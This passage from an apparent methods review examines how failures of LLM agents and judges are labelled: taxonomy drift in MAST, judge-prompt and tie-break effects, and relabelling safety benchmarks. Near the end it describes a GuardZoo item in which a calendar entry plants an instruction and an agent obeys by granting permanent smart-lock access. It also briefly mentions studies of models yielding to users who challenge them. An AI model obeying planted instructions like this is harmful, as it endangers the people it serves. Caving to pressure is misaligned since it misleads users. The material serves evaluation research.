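| **Task verification** | **31.4%** | **21.3%** | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | 8.6% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
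| No or incomplete verification | 9.2% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The definitions differ in how much a rater can observe directly. "Step repetition" means that an agent needlessly repeats a completed step, so a rater has to find the repetition and judge that it served no purpose. "Reasoning-action mismatch" means that an agent's actions don't follow from its stated reasoning, and the trace normally includes both the actions and the reasoning.

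"Information withholding" is harder to apply. It covers cases where an agent fails to pass on important information that could have affected another agent's decisions. The rater has to establish what the first agent knew and then imagine what the second would have done with it. "Fail to ask for clarification" also requires judgement, because the rater has to decide whether the available information was unclear enough to call for a question.

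In one of the paper's examples, a supervising agent in AppWorld has to log in to an account. The agent that handles the phone app has the information that the username should be a phone number but doesn't pass it on. The supervising agent keeps trying to log in with the wrong username and never asks what is wrong. A rater could blame the phone agent for withholding information, the supervising agent for failing to ask, or both.

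The names of the 14 categories stayed the same across the three versions. The scheme's name changed from MASFT in March to MAST in April. The first group went from "specification and system design failures" to "specification issues" and then "system design issues", while the third lost the words "and termination". Raters would choose the same categories under any of these names, but readers would interpret the group totals differently. A developer might respond to "specification issues" by rewriting the agents' instructions, which may do little to stop an agent from repeating its steps.

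The shares changed much more than the names. "Information withholding" fell from 6.0% to 0.9%, and "Ignored other agent's input" fell from 4.7% to 0.2% before rising to 1.9%. Some of this change is expected, because Cemri and colleagues added systems, tasks and models, and an LLM judge labelled the October collection.

However, new traces can't easily explain the change between March and April. The published percentages fit totals of 382 marks in March and 601 in April. On that basis, "Ignored other agent's input" fell from 18 marks to one, even though the collection had grown. Adding traces can reduce a category's share, but it can't remove marks from the old traces. If the March traces were still in the April collection, relabelling must have removed at least 17 of those marks.

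Over the same month, "Information withholding" fell from 23 marks to ten and "Fail to ask for clarification" rose from eight to 70. All three categories concern information that doesn't get from one agent to another. Their combined share of the marks barely changed, from 12.8% in March to 13.5% in April, but the split among them changed greatly. The simplest explanation is that the raters drew the boundaries between the categories differently in the two versions. That would suggest that MAST's broader distinctions carry over better than its finer ones, although the combined share fell to 9.6% in October.

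The released labels have changed as well. One public copy of the data marks one of the first ten ChatDev traces for "Ignored other agent's input", and another copy doesn't. A single trace has almost no effect on the totals, but this is another change in the same category.

### The LLM judge and the check on unseen systems

Cemri and colleagues labeled the 1,642 traces using OpenAI's o1 model as the LLM judge, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. The judge had an accuracy of 94% and a κ of 0.77 when compared with human labels.

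Like raw agreement, accuracy looks high when most categories don't apply to most traces. Of the judge's marks, 83% matched a human mark (precision), and the judge found 77% of the human marks (recall). Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the humans marked about 16% of the combinations of trace and category. A judge that never marked anything would therefore have been about 84% accurate.

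The same figures imply that the judge made about 92% as many marks as the humans did. Its missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not within each category. If it missed mostly one kind of failure and raised false alarms mostly for another, it would undercount the first and overcount the second even though the total was nearly right.

Cemri and colleagues also tested the judge without the worked examples. The judge hadn't taken part in the annotators' discussions, so it had to rely on the written definitions. Its κ was 0.58 without the examples and 0.77 with them. The definitions evidently conveyed much of the annotators' understanding, but some of it was in the examples. A person new to the scheme might do better than 0.58 with the definitions alone, since o1 may have missed things in such long traces.

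Cemri and colleagues tested the scheme on systems and benchmarks they hadn't used to develop it, and reported a κ of 0.79. This figure measures agreement between human raters, so it is evidence about the definitions, not about how well the LLM judge works on unfamiliar traces. They don't report how many traces the figure is based on.

The two new systems were Magentic-One and OpenManus. Magentic-One ran on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that hadn't been part of the development work. The only benchmark listed for OpenManus is ProgramDev, a set of small programming projects that ChatDev and MetaGPT had already worked on.

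A κ of 0.79 is good for a task that requires raters to follow several agents through thousands of lines. The drop from 0.88 may mean nothing, since κ also depends on how common the failures are and both samples were probably small. But agreement on the new traces doesn't show that the raters used the same threshold as before. They might, for example, have marked "Task derailment" more readily on GAIA questions than on programming projects.

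### Similar results elsewhere

Two other projects suggest that MAST's results are not a fluke. In one, a study of LLM judges that grade agents operating phone apps, two raters assigned root causes to cases the judge had gotten wrong. They agreed on 29 of 30 cases (κ = 0.957), and the researchers attributed this to their concrete definitions.

Thirty cases are enough to show that agreement was high. The 95% confidence interval for the raw agreement runs from 83% to almost 100%, and even 83% would give a κ of about 0.78. But the study can't show that the definitions were responsible, because it had no raters working with vaguer definitions for comparison. The first two rounds of MAST come closer to such a comparison, since κ rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after the annotators rewrote the scheme. However, the annotators had also spent hours talking to each other, which could have raised their agreement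 even without the rewrite.

In the other project, CritICL, judge models and humans agreed on failure modes with κ between 0.73 and 0.80, close to the 0.77 for MAST's judge. This agreement is harder to attribute to a private understanding among colleagues, since a model has only its prompt and training. These results don't show whether the models would agree with humans as closely on another dataset.

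### How much the agreement figures can support

In March, MAST's traces had about 2.5 marks each, so ten traces would have about 25 marks spread over 14 categories. Three categories would have an expected count below one at the March rates, and five would at the October rates. An agreement study of this size can provide some evidence about "Disobey task specification", but for "Disobey role specification" it can show little more than that both raters left it unmarked.

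The ten traces involve 140 yes-or-no decisions per rater, but this is a smaller sample than it sounds because the decisions about one trace are not independent. When a run goes badly wrong, many categories may apply at once. In one copy of the released labels, a single trace has nine of the 15 marks that the first ten ChatDev traces received in the first 12 categories. If raters happen to agree about a trace like that, their agreement on it accounts for much of the overall figure.

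A single κ for all the categories can also hide a category that raters don't apply consistently. Suppose two raters each make 25 marks in ten traces and agree on everything except "Information withholding", which one marks only in the third trace and the other only in the seventh. They disagree on two of 140 decisions, so their pooled κ is 0.95, but their κ for "Information withholding" alone is −0.11. By the same calculation, a pooled κ of 0.88 corresponds to about five disagreements, and all five could concern two or three rare categories.

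Pooling can also inflate κ by giving raters credit for knowing which categories are common, but this matters little for MAST. If two raters marked traces at random but used each category at its March rate, their pooled κ would be only about 0.07. The annotators must therefore have been responding to what was in the traces, and 0.88 is probably a fair measure of their agreement on the common categories.

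It is less clear that other people would agree as closely. The annotators who labelled the traces had also revised the definitions, and they had discussed borderline cases that the written version may not mention. If they had decided, for instance, that a second attempt after an error message doesn't count as "Step repetition", they would all apply that rule even if nobody wrote it down. Another team would have to decide for itself. Cemri and colleagues drew new traces for each round, which guards against memorised answers but doesn't solve this problem, because the raters stayed the same.

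Refining a scheme until raters agree may also change what it measures. The quickest way to end a dispute over a category is often to merge it with another, delete it, or redefine it by a surface feature. These changes make the labels more reliable but can remove distinctions that a developer needs. For example, raters would agree more often if "Information withholding" and "Fail to ask for clarification" were one category, but the developer would no longer know whether to fix the agent that withheld information or the one that failed to ask for it.

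Cemri and colleagues don't claim that MAST covers every possible failure. This matters more on a new benchmark, because MAST has no "Other" category. A rater who meets an unfamiliar failure has to stretch the nearest definition or leave the failure unmarked. Readers can't detect unmarked failures from the published shares, which still add up to 100%.

Researchers could test the written scheme with fairly little effort by having newcomers label the traces from the human agreement study using only the definitions, then calculating cross-kappa between their labels and the original annotators'. At present the test would have to be very small, because only the last round of released human labels uses the 14 published categories.

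## The case that labels depend on the labelling procedure

Cemri and colleagues treated disagreement between raters as a sign that their definitions needed more work. On another view, the failure count also depends on the prompt, the rule for choosing between labels and the items themselves, so a good definition isn't enough. Changing any of these can shift a failure rate by more than the differences researchers are trying to detect.

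Beesetty makes the fullest case for this view. Beesetty originally set out to measure how often models notice a condition and then drop it, a failure the paper calls Compositional Collapse. Twelve models attempted 22 school mathematics problems in translation, across eleven languages, which produced 2,316 graded records, including 1,546 failures. One LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the key and quoted any evidence it found for each failure category. By the judge's labels, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. Beesetty withdrew this result after checking how far it depended on the labelling procedure.

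### The order of the tests

Suppose a museum charges $12 per adult and $7 per child, and members get $3 off each adult ticket. Two adult members and three children should pay $39. In an invented solution, a model notes the discount and correctly calculates $21 for the children, but then counts the two adults at the full price of $24 and answers $45.

The solution mentions the discount and then drops it, which fits Compositional Collapse. It also fits Reasoning Drift, because its early steps are correct and the error comes later. Beesetty's classifier tested for Collapse first, so it would label this solution Collapse, but it would label it Drift if the two tests were swapped.

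The judge found evidence for more than one category in 775 of the 1,546 real failures (50.1%), and in 761 of those the categories were Collapse and Drift. This overlap is to be expected, since dropping a condition late in a solution is one way to introduce a late error.

Three categories each had their own test (the third covers broken output formats), so the classifier could run the tests in six orders. The table shows each main category's lowest and highest share of failures across those orders.

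| Category | Tested first | Tested last |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | 76.4% | 26.4% |
| Reasoning Drift | 64.7% | 14.9% |

A failure with evidence for several categories gets the label of whichever category is tested first, so the order of testing can change which category is most common. Collapse was the most common under three of the six orders and Drift under the other three.

Swapping only the Collapse and Drift tests made Drift the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. The experiment doesn't show whether its failures are easier to classify or whether the model is more likely to find evidence for only one category when it judges its own output.

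The order can also reverse a comparison between models. With Collapse first, 90.2% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures are labelled Collapse, compared with 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. With Drift first, 73.9% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures are labelled Drift, which leaves at most 26.1% for Collapse, compared with 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Using the same order for every model doesn't fix this, because the amount of overlap varies, from 38.7% for models that solved at least a tenth of the problems to 62.6% for the rest. Overlap could easily differ by as much between two benchmarks of different difficulty.

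Beesetty's remedy is to report the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order in which categories are tested. But this equals the share labelled Collapse when that category is tested first, so it is the highest share any order can give. Also publishing the share with evidence for Collapse alone would show readers the lowest.

Labels can depend on the labelling procedure even when fixed code, rather than a language model, assigns them. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models that answered requests, mostly in Polish, by calling weather tools. Each model was tested at several levels of quantisation (storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). The test software tagged each failure with everything that had gone wrong, and fixed code then assigned the first category that matched.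 For one model, Llama-PLLuM-8B, only 39 of 140 failures had tags from a single category. Checking the categories in reverse order would relabel the other 101, or 72%.

Sometimes a single mistake produces both labels. Another of Prejzner's models, Bielik-Minitron-7B, often wrote a tool's name in the field where the software expected an instruction to call a tool. The software rejected the step, which counted as a format error. The tool therefore never ran, which counted as a tool-use error. At the highest precision tested, 18 of the 21 failures that Prejzner classified for this model had both kinds of tag. Putting the format error first makes sense here because five of six runs in one affected group of tasks passed once software repaired the malformed steps. A tie-break based on cause is easier to defend than an arbitrary one, but evidence of the cause has to come from outside the classifier.

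*CTBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that troubleshoot telecom networks, publishes the priority rules that three experts used to label each failure. If an agent named both the wrong cause of a fault and the wrong device, the experts recorded only the wrong cause. Such rules probably raise agreement between raters, since they decide which label to use when more than one applies, but the final labels don't show how often that happened.

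Researchers can avoid ties by allowing several labels per failure, as Cemri and colleagues do. In *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, 599 failed runs (18.9%) showed both lost context and repeated backtracking, and a single label would have hidden one of the two. But allowing several labels makes the shares harder to interpret. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, also allows several labels and reports each category as a share of all labels, not of all failed runs. If raters add second labels more freely, the shares of the other categories fall even though those failures have not changed.

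### The instructions

A tie-break matters only after the judge has found evidence for a category, and the instructions affect how readily it finds any. To test the judge, Beesetty gave 179 solutions to eleven native speakers, one per language. They marked whether each final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

The reviewers and the judge agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were correct (κ = 0.932), but on the 142 solutions the reviewers considered wrong, κ for Collapse was only 0.093, as calculated earlier. Both could evidently follow the solutions, so the difficulty was in applying the category.

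A κ that low may mean either that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that it is clear enough but the judge applies it oddly. Comparing one judge with one person can't show which. Beesetty therefore asked a second native speaker of each language to label the same 142 solutions without seeing the earlier labels. The second reviewers answered "Unclear" for 21 of them, which left 121 for comparison.

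If people agree with each other but not with the judge, the problem must be either the model or its prompt. Beesetty gave the same model the reviewers' exact instructions and had it relabel the solutions. The table shows the results.

| Raters compared | Solutions | κ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First reviewers and judge, original prompt | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second reviewers and judge, original prompt | 121 | 0.094 |
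| First reviewers and judge, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second reviewers and judge, reviewers' instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge under its two prompts | 106 | 0.197 |

The second reviewers' labels show that people can apply the category consistently, at least with these instructions. The 95% confidence interval for their κ with the first reviewers is 0.51 to 0.79, so even the low end is far above the judge's original figures. The results from the reworded prompt show that the model can apply the category too. With the reviewers' instructions, its labels agreed much better with those of either group of reviewers than with its own earlier labels. It also marked 44.3% of the solutions as Collapse, close to the reviewers' 40.5% and 42.1%.

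Using a second model instead of a second person to check the labels would have been misleading. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed moderately with the original judge (κ = 0.333) but hardly at all with either group of reviewers (κ = 0.064 and 0.090). A researcher who compared only the two models might have concluded that the category was difficult but usable, and kept the faulty prompt.

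The improvement is a little smaller than it looks. The reworded prompt let the judge answer "Unclear", which it did for 15 of the 121 solutions, probably some of the harder ones. When those 15 are excluded, the original judge's κ with the second reviewers also rises, from 0.094 to 0.147 on the remaining 106. Excluding them therefore explains a small part of the gain, and most of the rise to 0.636 must come from the prompt.

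It is unknown which part of the prompt made the difference, because Beesetty changed several parts at once. The two prompts differed in how wide the definition was, in the original's instruction that the judge work from the answer key, and in the other ways described earlier. Someone writing a prompt for another benchmark can't tell from this experiment whether adding one example would be enough.

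Two other projects also measured agreement between people, and their results suggest that the disagreement comes from the category rather than the labelling procedure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Its judge agreed with a human expert at κ = 0.52, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.54. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), raters decided whether a model held its position or gave in when challenged. Two people agreed at κ = 0.395, while the judge agreed with people at 0.405 to 0.469 on the same items. That comparison used only 30 items, so each figure could easily be off by 0.3. Still, in both projects the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so rewriting the judge's prompt would probably do little to improve agreement unless the definitions changed too.

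#### How much wording alone matters

Beesetty's two prompts differed in meaning as well as in wording. To isolate wording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 LLM judges 880 items under pairs of instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged, which allowed them to calculate:

effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeats of one wording

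The subtraction matters because a judge may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of their tasks, but the loss met their preset threshold for a meaningful effect on only two. It was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five. In a smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. None of these tasks involved failure categories, but the results suggest that wording alone can change some labels. The much larger gap in Beesetty's study probably comes more from the change in meaning than from the change in wording.

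Such changes in labels can also alter the conclusions drawn from comparing datasets. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether one party's manifestos take a certain position more often than another's. This is much like testing whether a failure is more common in one benchmark than in another. Even labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses.

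In their analysis of causes, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, while the nature of the task accounted for 21%. This means only that no style of prompt was reliably safer than the others. The choice of prompt could still change the conclusion about a particular hypothesis. By selecting among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

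Beesetty's judge responded strongly to new instructions, but researchers can't assume that another judge will follow a better prompt. In one test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave its judge the same conversation twice, with the criterion reversed the second time. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and any faulty ones would lower these figures, although the researchers checked a selection by hand.

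### When people agree and judge passes do not

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) examines whether quantisation, which can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged, changes its reasoning. An LLM judge sorted 30,000 solutions from five models into six categories. Two people labelled 300 of them and agreed on 93.0% (κ = 0.906). All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer came with enough reasoning, and the two people agreed perfectly on the four categories for wrong answers.

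Oladri and colleagues then compared two passes of LLM judging over another 600 solutions. The passes agreed on 71.3% overall, but agreement varied greatly by category.

| Category | Meaning | Solutions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Correct, with sound steps | 227 | 90.3% |
| Hollow Convergence | Correct, but the reasoning is incomplete | 73 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut Collapse | Skips required steps | 155 | 80.6% |
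| Premise Hijacking | Accepts a false assumption | 85 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | Carries on past the right answer | 13 | 7.7% |
| Confidence Snowballing | Carries an early error through | 36 | 0.0% |

The two people always agreed about Confidence Snowballing, but the two judge passes never did. High agreement between people shows that the category is usable, but it is little evidence of how reliably a judge applies it to the other 29,700 solutions. The paper doesn't compare the people's labels with the judge's. It is also unclear whether both passes used the same model, so the disagreement could come from one model labelling inconsistently or from two models applying the definitions differently.

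This affects one of the paper's main results. In the smallest model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, quantisation appeared to cut Confidence Snowballing from 15.8% to 0.2% of wrong answers and to raise Shortcut Collapse from 44% to 78%. Oladri and colleagues call the fall only suggestive and the rise more robust. But the two changes may not be independent, because both categories are shares of the same total. The paper doesn't report which labels the other pass gave to the 36 disputed solutions. If it labelled many of them Shortcut Collapse, part of the rise could come from inconsistent labelling between the two categories.

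### Defective items

Overall, Beesetty's judge marked Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did, and almost all of this gap came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Beesetty read the problems rather than assume that the judge was too harsh in languages where models write poor solutions.

The Bengali and Telugu solutions all came from one round of the experiment, which used two versions of a single problem. In the English text, each of Ibrahim's dogs has 13 puppies with spots, so all 702 of his puppies are spotted and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations mention the 13 puppies but leave out the spots. The answer to those versions should be 99 out of 900, or 11%, and the Bengali solutions reported 11%. None of the twelve models matched the answer key in either language.

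The judge was instructed to work from the key. The solutions mentioned Ibrahim's puppies but left them out of the spotted total, and the judge marked 27 of the 32 as Collapse. The two groups of reviewers marked 4 and 8 as Collapse. A reviewer in the second group, who didn't know about the suspected error, noted that the model had counted no spots because the text didn't mention any.

The ratio of judge marks to reviewer marks is 4.18 in this round, and excluding the round lowers the overall ratio from 1.81 to 1.17. Part of the gap in this round is still unexplained, because the judge also marked far more solutions than the reviewers did in languages where the translation was intact (76% against 28%). Most of those solutions were in Telugu, for which Beesetty was the first reviewer.

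The defect explains much of the gap in the rates but little of the disagreement about individual solutions. Without the puppy problem, κ between the judge and the first reviewers is still only 0.180. Comparisons of rates and labels can therefore fail for different reasons in the same study.

Beesetty had already run a simple automated check that compares the numbers in every translation of a problem. It caught the Chinese apartment problem described earlier, where a number had disappeared. It missed the puppy problem because the 13 is still there.

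Errors like these can account for most of an apparent difference between datasets. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. GPT5 originally scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English. One German problem should have asked how many girls were not in the scouts, but the "not" was missing. The scoring code also misread number formats, so that a French "2.000", meaning two thousand, became 2. Correcting the problems and the code reduced the gap to 1.2 points. This may slightly understate the true gap, because Peter and colleagues concentrated on problems that most strong models had failed and revised them until models could solve them. Even so, many of the original French failures were correct answers, and anyone sorting them into failure categories would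 have mislabelled them.

Scoring rules can cause the same problem without any translation. Prejzner found that the scoring software rejected correct results when a model returned a number where the rules required text. Accepting these results raised the largest model's score from two to nine on one set of ten tasks. Another rule, which the prompt didn't mention, failed any model that used a tool on certain tasks. A classifier would label these runs as format errors or tool misuse.

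Oladri and colleagues illustrate their categories with short examples, and two of the supposedly wrong answers are correct as printed. In the Shortcut Collapse example, a car travelling at 60 mph for 2.5 hours does cover 150 miles, and in the Confidence Snowballing example, 12 marbles plus three times as many does make 48. The examples are abridged, so the original questions may have been different. If they weren't, the judge assigned failure types to correct answers.

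### How far Beesetty's evidence reaches

Beesetty's paper is a single-author preprint that covers one category, which the author defined, and one main judge prompt. The 22 problems come from eight underlying structures with the numbers changed, so there is little variety for a set of 2,316 records. The human sample is small and uneven, with Bengali and Telugu making up 52 of the 142 solutions but covering just two problems. Each round had one reviewer per language, so the reviewer's strictness can't be separated from how often models drop conditions in that language.

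The two groups of reviewers may also have agreed because they looked for solutions like the example they were both given, a clear case in which a model works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. The judge received the same example with their instructions. Testing the category with a different example, or with none, would show how much of the agreement depends on this one.

This limitation partly supports the view that a well-defined scheme can carry over. The reviewers reached a κ of 0.659 with only a short definition and one example, without discussing the solutions with each other. Examples also helped MAST's judge. The written instructions may simply need more than a definition.

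Beesetty had no independent standard for checking the labels, so the paper doesn't claim that the reviewers were right and the judge wrong. It also doesn't claim that failure categories are useless. Its 179 solutions are too few to test whether the disagreements would change how models rank. Other schemes may have the same problems, but this is still a hypothesis, which Prejzner's results make more plausible for tie-breaks.

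### Four checks before comparing rates

Beesetty recommends four checks before researchers compare failure rates between models:

1. Change the order of the tests, if the classifier uses one. If the most common category changes, report the share of failures with any evidence for each category. This takes one more pass over the existing labels.
2. Report how often categories occur together. This costs nothing once the labels exist.
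3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample of six languages showed almost no gap in rates (62.1% for the judge and 58.6% for the reviewers), because the first languages to come back were those in which models did best.
4. If the judge marks a category more often than people do, find the items responsible before describing the gap as a bias of the judge.

The third check can distinguish a vague category from a faulty prompt only if two people label each item, as in Beesetty's study.

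To compare datasets, researchers would have to run all four checks on each one, because category overlap and the number of defective items can differ. The human samples don't have to be large. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. But if a category covers about 40% of failures, a random sample of 100 from each dataset can't reliably distinguish a true gap of less than about 14 percentage points from sampling error.

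## The case for relabelling or refitting the categories for each dataset

Checking the old labels on every dataset takes work and may only show that they can't be compared. A third view is that researchers should assume from the start that neither old labels nor a fixed scheme will carry over. They can then relabel every item under one set of instructions, which makes the counts easier to compare. Or they can refit the categories to each dataset's failures, which describes that dataset better but may leave it with few categories in common with any other.

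### Why label mapping goes wrong

Label mapping is attractive because a table with a few dozen rows can translate the labels on any number of items. It works when everything in an old category belongs in the same new one. For example, a table can send both "hate speech" and "discrimination" to a broader category that covers the two. But if some items in an old category belong in one new category and some in another, a table isn't enough, because choosing between them requires reading each item.

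The safety datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix each have a category for violence. BeaverTails calls its category "violence, aiding and abetting", and WildGuardMix calls its own "violence and physical harm". Mo and colleagues merged them when they built GuardZoo, a benchmark that pools nine datasets. Judging by the names alone, the BeaverTails category is wider, because a request for help hiding a bicycle that a friend stole could count as aiding and abetting even though nobody gets hurt.

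Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 items in one dataset have the BeaverTails label, of which 120 are about violence and 80 are about helping with non-violent crimes. A second dataset of the same size has 120 items about violence, all under the WildGuardMix label. Mapping both labels to "physical harm" gives 200 cases in the first dataset and 120 in the second, so violence looks two-thirds more common in the first. Raters who reread the items would find 120 about violence in each. Mapping the BeaverTails label to a non-violent category would be worse, since it would misplace 120 items instead of 80.

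Mapping also can't recover what the first annotators never recorded. Two of GuardZoo's sources, ToxicChat and S-Eval, have only a safe-or-unsafe label, so there is no category to map. Similarly, if an old scheme had no privacy category, its annotators may have marked a request for a stranger's home address as safe, and the request will keep that label after mapping even if the new scheme forbids it.

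### Relabelling everything: GuardZoo

GuardZoo contains 32,460 items, which range from single prompts to records of agents using tools. Mo and colleagues matched overlapping categories across the nine sources, which left 19. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. They decided against mapping the old labels onto these 15 categories because it would introduce mismatches and noise.

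Instead, Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) label every item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, list the categories it violated. They accepted the labels only if all three models gave the same verdict and categories, which happened for 20,133 items, or 62%. Human annotators labelled the other 12,327, using the definitions and examples from the original datasets. The annotators first had to pass an exam, the researchers reviewed an initial batch of 200 conversations themselves, and daily spot checks followed.

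Mo and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, so it is unclear how much noise mapping would have introduced. They could measure this noise by mapping the labels of the sources that have categories and counting how many differ from the new labels. They also don't report how often the human annotators agreed with one another.

Tests of safety filters on GuardZoo offer some indirect evidence. Qwen3Guard-8B, an existing filter, correctly judged 76% of GuardZoo's test items as safe or unsafe. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 37.5 out of 100 for naming the right categories of unsafe items. Training on GuardZoo's labels raised that score to 71.8, so much of the original difficulty seems to have come from the unfamiliar category scheme.

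A filter may apply a shared scheme less well to some datasets than to others. Mo and colleagues also trained filters on seven of the sources and tested them on the other two. The score of their own system, RouteGuard-4B, fell from 71.9 to 53.1 for categories and from 91.5 to 66.1 for recognising unsafe items. Researchers adding a tenth dataset therefore can't rely solely on a filter trained on the first nine to relabel it.

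### Relabelling only where necessary: Omni-UBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a less labour-intensive combination of manual inspection and direct label mapping for *Omni-UBench*, a benchmark of 183,977 queries in text, images, audio and video, drawn from 37 sources and sorted into ten risk categories. They inspected every source by hand. For most sources, they judged the old categories clear and compatible and mapped the labels directly.

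Wang and colleagues relabelled items that had missing or conflicting labels, or whose old category covered several of the new risks. Several language models voted on each of these items, and the category with the most votes was assigned if it passed a threshold, such as two out of four. People corrected the items on which the models agreed least. The researchers had also revised the prompt until the models' labels were consistent enough with human ones.

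This procedure would catch the aiding-and-abetting problem if the inspectors noticed that the category was too wide. They might not, because annotators can use a category more broadly or narrowly than its definition suggests. Relabelling a random hundred items from each "compatible" source would take little work and would show whether the inspectors were right.

The two benchmarks also differ in how many categories an item can have. Wang and colleagues give each unsafe query one risk category, while GuardZoo allows several, and 35% of its unsafe items have at least two. In one such item, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent obeys. GuardZoo labels the item as an agent-safety failure, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

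Both benchmarks draw on AEGIS2.0, WildGuard, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. Any items that appear in both would make a ready-made shared sample, at least where both teams labelled only the prompt. Comparing the two teams' labels for these items would show how much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the labelling.

### What agreement among models can hide

Under GuardZoo's rule, the three models settle a safe item by agreeing that it is safe, but they settle an unsafe item only if they also assign exactly the same categories out of 15. Unsafe items, especially those with several categories, therefore probably went to human annotators more often. A project that dropped the disputed items to save money would lose many of its hardest cases, and its categories would look clearer than they are.

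Mo and colleagues avoid that loss by sending disputed items to people. They call GuardZoo human-annotated, but models alone labelled three-fifths of it, and the mix of raters can vary between sources. If agent records cause more disputes than chat messages, people will label a larger share of the records than of the messages. A difference between the two sources could then come from the raters, even if the written definitions are the same.

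Models can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose that three models each judge 900 of 1,000 items correctly as safe or unsafe. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on about 729 items and all three wrong on only one, leaving 270 disputed items for people to label. Now suppose that half of each model's 100 mistakes fall on the same 50 items. The models will then agree on about 858 items, of which 50 are wrong. The process would look more successful because disputes would fall to 142, but the share of accepted labels that are wrong would rise from about 0.1% to nearly 6%.

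Mo and colleagues chose models from three companies to reduce this risk, arguing that this limits biases specific to any one provider. Using several providers can't remove a bias that all three share, for example because their models learned from similar text. People could measure the problem by labelling a random few hundred of the 20,133 unanimous items, but Mo and colleagues don't report such a check.

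### Building categories from the errors

Relabelling still requires a scheme. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, build theirs from models' mistakes. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is a fixed scheme they produced with it.

ErrorMap first analyzes each wrong answer separately. A language model receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer for each requirement, and identifies the first major error. It then describes that error in a short phrase of its own. In one case, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula that didn't apply to those planes and got 166 instead of 48. ErrorMap described the error as "Misapplication of General Position Formula".

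Next, the language model reads a batch of these phrases and proposes categories. It revises them as it reads further batches, then reviews the final list for overlaps. Finally, it assigns each phrase to one category. It can repeat the process inside a category to produce subcategories. The model placed the error about the planes under "Computation Error", then "Formula Misapplication Error", then "Spatial Geometry Error".

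To make ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly 7,000 in all. They pooled these failures before building the categories, so they never had to reconcile 35 separate schemes. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, including "Missing Required Element", "Factual Error" and "Unit Conversion Error". Anyone can apply these to new failures without building categories again.

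#### How stable the categories are

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the categories twice, once with a 15% sample and a reworded prompt, and once with a 5% sample and a smaller model. They compared the results by hand with the original 17 categories. The table shows some of the matches.

| Original category | Larger sample, reworded prompt | Smaller sample, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Reasoning Error | Same name | Causal Misinterpretation; Conceptual Misunderstanding |
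| Missing Required Element | Missing Required Content; Tone/Style Mismatch; Policy Violation | Constraint Violation; Failure to Follow Instructions; Overlooking Constraints |
| Factual Error | Factual Inaccuracy | None |
| Naming/Symbol Error | Data Retrieval or Lookup Error | None |
| Unit Conversion Error | Incorrect Data Handling | Incorrect Data Handling |

The larger run matched 15 of the 17 categories and the smaller run matched nine. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the method is robust for common errors, and the smaller run recovered eight of the ten most common categories. But some matches are generous. A wrong variable name and a failed data lookup, for example, need different fixes. Two teams that ran ErrorMap on the same failures might agree on the main themes but be unable to compare counts by category.

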